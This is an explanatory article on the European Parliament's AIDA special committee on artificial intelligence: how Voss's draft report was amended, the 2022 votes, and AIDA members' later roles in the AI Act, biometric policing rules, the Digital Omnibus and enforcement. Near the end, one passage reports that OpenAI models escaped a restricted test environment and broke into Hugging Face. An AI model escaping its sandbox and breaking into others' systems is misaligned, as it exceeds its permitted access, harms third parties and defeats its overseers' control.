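Luca Bertuzzi (2022) reported that progressive groups found the draft's overall narrative too focused on a global competition that Europe was bound to lose. Many changes of tone address that criticism. In paragraph 6, Voss had described the technology race as a "fight for survival" in which the EU might become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". In the same paragraph of the final report, the competition is a priority, and the danger is that Europe will have to follow rules set by others. The committee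 added fundamental rights to the list of things at risk. It also wrote that some companies, as well as autocratic governments, used digital tools for manipulation (4), whereas Voss had mentioned only authoritarian states and their proxies.

The committee also took the present risks of AI more seriously. According to paragraph 14 of the draft, the vast majority of AI systems were "almost or even completely risk-free", and only a very small number of uses needed regulation. In the final report, most systems were "low-risk" and "some" uses were risky (17). Voss had wanted companies to regulate low-risk AI themselves (draft 108), but the committee thought many of these uses might need transparency rules (133).

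Voss also wrote that many fears about AI rested on hypothetical ideas such as superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and that there were "significant doubts" whether such AI was possible at all (draft 13). The committee kept the doubts but deleted the word "significant" and a reference to machines breaking free from human control. It then added that racial and sex discrimination by AI systems was already happening and that legislators had to deal with it (16). Voss had used the remoteness of superintelligence as a reason to worry less about AI, but the committee turned to existing harms.

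Voss kept his central idea that the law should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology as such. The committee weakened this slightly by changing "not" to "not always" (133). This matters for facial recognition, because a moratorium restricts a technology, not a single use of it. Voss also kept the economic core of the roadmap. He could still write that the EU met none of the conditions for exploiting AI fully in the explanatory statement at the end of the report, which the rapporteur writes and members do not vote on. The committee had deleted the same claim from the text it adopted.

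In paragraph 158 of the draft, he also proposed that the Parliament set up a digital committee "with legislative powers", which could have taken laws on AI away from LIBE and IMCO. The final report only asks the Parliament to handle disputes over responsibility better (paragraph 126) and its relevant committees to follow up the recommendations (paragraph 297). The standing committees therefore kept the protection they had secured when the Parliament founded AIDA.

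### The votes of March and May 2022

AIDA adopted the report on 22 March by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. All the EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA members who took part voted in favour, including Voss and Tudorache, as did two members without a group. Barrena Arza and Sandra Pereira of The Left voted against, and the three ECR and three ID members abstained. Sippel is on the attendance list but missing from the roll call, and the European Parliament's minutes contain no explanation. All six S&D members who voted supported the report, so her absence from the roll call is poor evidence of dissent. Ansip called the result "a good vision paper" in a statement carried by IEU Monitoring.

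The plenary then adopted the report on 3 May, by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* breaks down the vote by political group and shows that members also voted on amendments.

| Group | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 63 | 0 | 2 |
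| ID | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| ECR | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| No group | 25 | 5 | 6 |

The report won 118 more votes than Vitanov's resolution had received in October, mostly because of the EPP. Nearly all EPP members had opposed Vitanov's text, but all 155 who voted in May supported AIDA's. The larger majority does not mean that the Parliament had come to agree about surveillance, since the report left out the ban and the moratorium. The EPP could therefore vote for it, and the other groups lost little because the October resolution remained the Parliament's position on police use of AI.

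The Left did not accept the bargain. The report did not contain the ban the group had demanded a year earlier. It did include the reference to Article 16 that the group's members had asked for, but the reference only names a right that the EU treaty already protects.

The groups that supported the report stressed different parts of it. In its statement on the vote, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2022), the S&D said that AI must not become "a tool for a surveillance society". The European Parliament's official summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, begins with the global competition for technological leadership and Europe's lag behind China and the United States. Agence Europe's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030* presented the text as a plan for closing the EU's gap in AI, while noting the need to balance this with fundamental rights. The EPP Group included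 the final report in its published conclusions on AIDA, alongside a joint contribution by Voss and the group's coordinator, Eva Maydell.

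## From the special committee to the AI Act, 2022–2026

On the day of the plenary vote, the Parliament said in a statement carried by IEU Monitoring that AIDA's report would "feed into" its work on the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator in AIDA, wanted the law to take up the report's main points, according to ALDE Party's *European Parliament endorses roadmap for EU leadership on AI* (2022). The EPP Group later wrote that its approach in the committee had "greatly influenced the EU AI Act".

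Officials were more cautious about the connection between AIDA and the AI Act. Bertuzzi reported in March 2022 that several of them warned against exaggerating it, because the negotiations on the Act would be much tougher. A colleague accused Voss of trying to link the two files. A link would have helped Voss, who was only one of twelve shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act, because he could have cited wording from AIDA as the Parliament's settled view.

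The claim is easiest to test on particular ideas. An idea that entered the Act through AIDA should appear in the 2022 resolution but not in the Commission's proposal of April 2021.

### Members who worked on both files

An early edition of the Parliament research service's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* provisionally listed IMCO as the only lead committee, with Benifei as rapporteur and Hahn as a shadow rapporteur. After a long dispute between committees, LIBE became joint lead in December 2021 and Tudorache became its co-rapporteur, with more than three months left as AIDA's chair.

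Other AIDA members also took on roles in the work on the AI Act. A later edition of the research service's briefing, *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), lists the shadow rapporteurs. Voss and Maydell wrote opinions, which a committee uses to propose changes to a law that another committee is leading on. The title page of the lead committees' report names them both (European Parliament, 2023).

| Member | Role in AIDA | Role on the AI Act |
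|---|---|---|
| Dragoș Tudorache (Renew) | Chair | Co-rapporteur for LIBE |
| Axel Voss (EPP) | Rapporteur | Shadow rapporteur, and author of the legal affairs committee's opinion |
| Eva Maydell (EPP) | Group coordinator | Author of the industry committee's opinion |
| Svenja Hahn (Renew) | Group coordinator | Shadow rapporteur |
| Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens/EFA) | Substitute | Shadow rapporteur |
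| Jörgen Warborn (EPP) | Substitute | Shadow rapporteur for a committee opinion |
| Henna Virkkunen (EPP) | Substitute | Commissioner responsible for the Act since December 2024 |

Some of them put their names to hundreds of amendments to the AI Act. Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 460 for Maydell, and Parltrack lists 363 for Hahn. These numbers measure effort more than success, since members often sign amendments together and committees reject many of them.

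The overlap is strong evidence that AIDA's members shaped the AI Act, but weaker evidence that the committee itself did. Political groups with few AI specialists tend to give the same people every AI post, so Hahn and Voss might have negotiated the Act even if AIDA had never existed. LIBE also had a more direct route into the negotiations through Petar Vitanov, who had written its report on police AI and was a shadow rapporteur for the S&D.

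Tudorache is the best case for a personal link. In a statement quoted by ActuIA, he described the task on the AI Act as balancing fundamental rights with competitiveness and innovation, much as he had described AIDA's task in 2020. But he worked on the two texts at almost the same time. His and Benifei's draft report on the AI Act (European Parliament, 2022) is dated 20 April 2022, two weeks before the plenary adopted AIDA's resolution. The draft already added predictive policing to the list of banned practices. That idea came from his LIBE work, as AIDA's recommendations on policing did not mention it.

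### Ideas the Commission had already proposed

According to Bertuzzi, AIDA's report included Voss's text on the risk-based approach, regulatory sandboxes and police use of AI. The Commission had covered all three subjects in April 2021, seven months before Voss presented his draft.

The Commission set out the risk-based approach in a white paper in February 2020, four months before the Parliament created AIDA. Its 2021 proposal divided AI systems into those it would prohibit, high-risk systems with strict requirements, systems that needed only some transparency, and a large remainder with few or no duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a history of the law, credits this approach to the Commission. AIDA's endorsement may have made the principle easier for sceptical members to accept, but none of the main groups opposed it.

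A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The Commission's proposal provided for sandboxes but let member states decide whether to set them up, whereas the Act requires them to do so. AIDA had supported sandboxes, so it may deserve some credit for this change, though the governments also rewrote these provisions in their own position of December 2022.

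The Commission had classed many police uses of AI as high-risk and required human oversight of them. It also wanted a judge or an independent authority to approve live biometric identification in public. That condition is in recital 21 of the proposal, which Warborn later tried to amend (Parltrack, *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*). AIDA's general call for democratic and human oversight of police AI added little to these rules.

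AIDA more plausibly influenced the Act's definition of AI. The Commission had written its own definition, with a list of programming techniques in an annex. The EPP Group says it used AIDA to promote the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, so that Europe and its allies would define AI the same way. In 2023 the Parliament adopted a definition aligned with the OECD's, and the Act's definition is also aligned with it. Maydell was well placed to carry the idea from AIDA to the Act. But the OECD had published its definition in 2019, and anyone looking for an international standard would have found it without AIDA.

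In November 2024 Voss and Hahn asked the Commission in writing how to tell an AI system from a simple statistical procedure under the new definition. The reply took months and left many questions open, according to Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025).

AIDA was one of several bodies that wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies as well as public authorities, and it was not the first. The Commission had proposed a ban only for public authorities. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a wider ban in June 2021. The governments extended it to private actors in their December 2022 text, and the Act covers both.

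### Biometric identification, from ban to exceptions

AIDA's members had left facial recognition out of their report, so the negotiators had no existing compromise on the subject to build on. Benifei acknowledged this on the day of AIDA's plenary vote, when he promised that the S&D would keep fighting biometric recognition in public spaces.

The Parliament had expected IMCO and LIBE to vote on the AI Act in September 2022. They did so on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the committees added bans on:

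- live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places
- the same kind of identification in recorded images, unless a judge had authorised it for prosecuting a serious crime
- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past behaviour
- emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools
- indiscriminate collection of faces from social media or security cameras to build databases

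Most of this had been LIBE's position since 2021. The ban on live use was clearer than in the Vitanov report because it no longer depended on what counted as mass surveillance. For recorded images, the committees sought weaker limits than the 2021 moratorium, which had made no exception for suspects. The plenary backed the committees on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting EPP members' attempt to restore exceptions to the ban on live use.

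The member states' governments wanted more freedom for their police. They had also excluded national security, defence and military uses from the law. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after meetings in five different months, and the Parliament gave up the complete ban. Under Article 5 of the Act, police may use live identification in public places only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

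- finding missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery

Police can do this only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and member states may choose not to. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

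| Text | Live identification in public | Identification in recorded images | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Banned for police, with exceptions | High-risk | High-risk |
| AIDA's resolution, 2022 | No specific position | No specific position | No specific position |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Banned | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Banned |
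| AI Act, 2024 | Banned for police, with exceptions | High-risk, with approval required in many cases | Banned if based only on profiling or personality |

The Act's rules on live identification are closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Parliament's position. The exceptions are nearly the same as those Tomislav Sokol of the EPP defended in October 2021. The Parliament did narrow them, since the Commission would have let police look for suspects in 32 categories of crime. The ban on predictive policing also shrank. It covers only forecasts about individuals, so forecasts about neighbourhoods, which Vitanov's report had also criticised, remain legal.

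The law now permits something similar to what Voss had recommended in his AIDA draft, a recommendation the committee had deleted. He was still not satisfied with the Act as a whole. Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) reported that in March 2024 he sent the Commission suggestions for repairing what he saw as the Act's weaknesses. The plenary approved the Act that month by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

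### General-purpose AI

AIDA had described AI mainly as a tool for narrow tasks, which suited the risk-based approach. A regulator can judge the risk of a program that sorts job applications, for example, because the regulator knows the program's purpose.

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can sort job applications, write computer code and answer medical questions. Its developer doesn't know every use in advance, so rules that depend on the use cannot fully cover the model. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific provisions for such models. The governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their position in December 2022, and the Parliament added duties for developers of large models in June 2023. The final Act sets rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable, which could pose a "systemic risk".

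These rules apply to a model whatever people use it for. AIDA had wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and "not always" the technology. That wording left room for this exception, though nobody in the committee had planned it.

AIDA members like Voss and Tudorache worked on safeguards for powerful new systems such as ChatGPT as negotiators of the AI Act rather than as members of the committee. AIDA's mandate ended in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Manfred Weber nonetheless credited the committee's members with preparing these safeguards in his foreword to the EPP Group's conclusions on AIDA.

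### The civil liberties committee after 2024

Tudorache left the Parliament in 2024, and that year's election changed LIBE's membership. The new committee soon had to decide whether to extend Europol's powers again, under a law against migrant smuggling that the Commission had proposed in November 2023. The law would give the police agency more data and staff. LIBE cut the proposal back in its position of 20 May 2025, but according to EDRi's *LIBE vote on Europol reform blow to the Commission* (2025), a statement by a coalition of rights groups, the result still legitimised growing surveillance.

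The committee then approved a deal with the governments on 5 November 2025, by 59 votes to 10, with 4 abstentions. The deal gives Europol 50 million euros, 50 more staff and wider scope to process biometric data in support of national authorities, as Biometric Update's *EU lawmakers approve regulation to expand Europol’s capabilities in biometric data processing* reported. Rights groups and the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked members to reject it, according to Digital Watch's *LIBE backs new Europol Regulation despite data protection and discrimination warnings*. The plenary passed it on 25 November by 556 votes to 74, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Fight against smuggling networks*.

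In 2021 LIBE had backed Vitanov's much more restrictive text. The two votes are not directly comparable, because the Europol law concerns an agency's files on smuggling and does not allow live cameras to identify people in the street. LIBE had also supported a wider Europol mandate in 2021. Still, a majority of almost six to one for more biometric processing suggests that resistance to police use of such data had weakened.

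LIBE also helped to amend the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of changes meant to make the Act easier to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the Parliament's research service, explains that member states had been slow to name enforcement authorities and that technical standards for high-risk systems were late. LIBE and IMCO again led jointly, with Michael McNamara (Renew, Ireland) as LIBE's co-rapporteur and Arba Kokalari (EPP, Sweden) as IMCO's.

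The two committees adopted their position in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They accepted a delay to the rules for high-risk systems but replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. In June, the plenary approved the deal reached with the governments by 423 votes to 57. The 174 abstentions, recorded in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, suggest that many members were unhappy with the deal but did not want to block it. The changes have been in force since July.

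The rules for most high-risk uses, including biometrics, policing, justice and border control, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) criticises the Act as too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". But the delay matters to people whom the police search for in recorded images, because the requirement to get approval for such searches is one of the postponed rules. Data protection law still applies to these searches.

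With the omnibus, members also returned to a complaint Voss made in 2021, that data protection rules left developers with too little data to find bias. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data for this purpose. The omnibus extends the permission to other systems, and LIBE and IMCO insisted that developers use it only where strictly necessary.

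Their most visible addition was a ban on "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. McNamara called the apps a way of humiliating people, mostly women. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day later.

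### Voss and the enforcement of the Act

The Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its unit for evaluating these models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was unclear whether the Commission could intervene, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

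Voss criticised the Commission for failing to keep up, telling a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In his AIDA draft he had treated machines breaking free from human control as a hypothetical fear, but he now wanted stronger enforcement of a law that requires companies to guard against losing control of their models.

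He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability, the question of who pays when AI causes harm, on which he had drafted a resolution in 2020. The Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Benifei discussed the gaps this left with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, and the S&D called for the directive's return in a plenary debate in October 2026. Kokalari, from Voss's own group, replied that the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Voss's position on liability was now closer to Benifei's than to hers.
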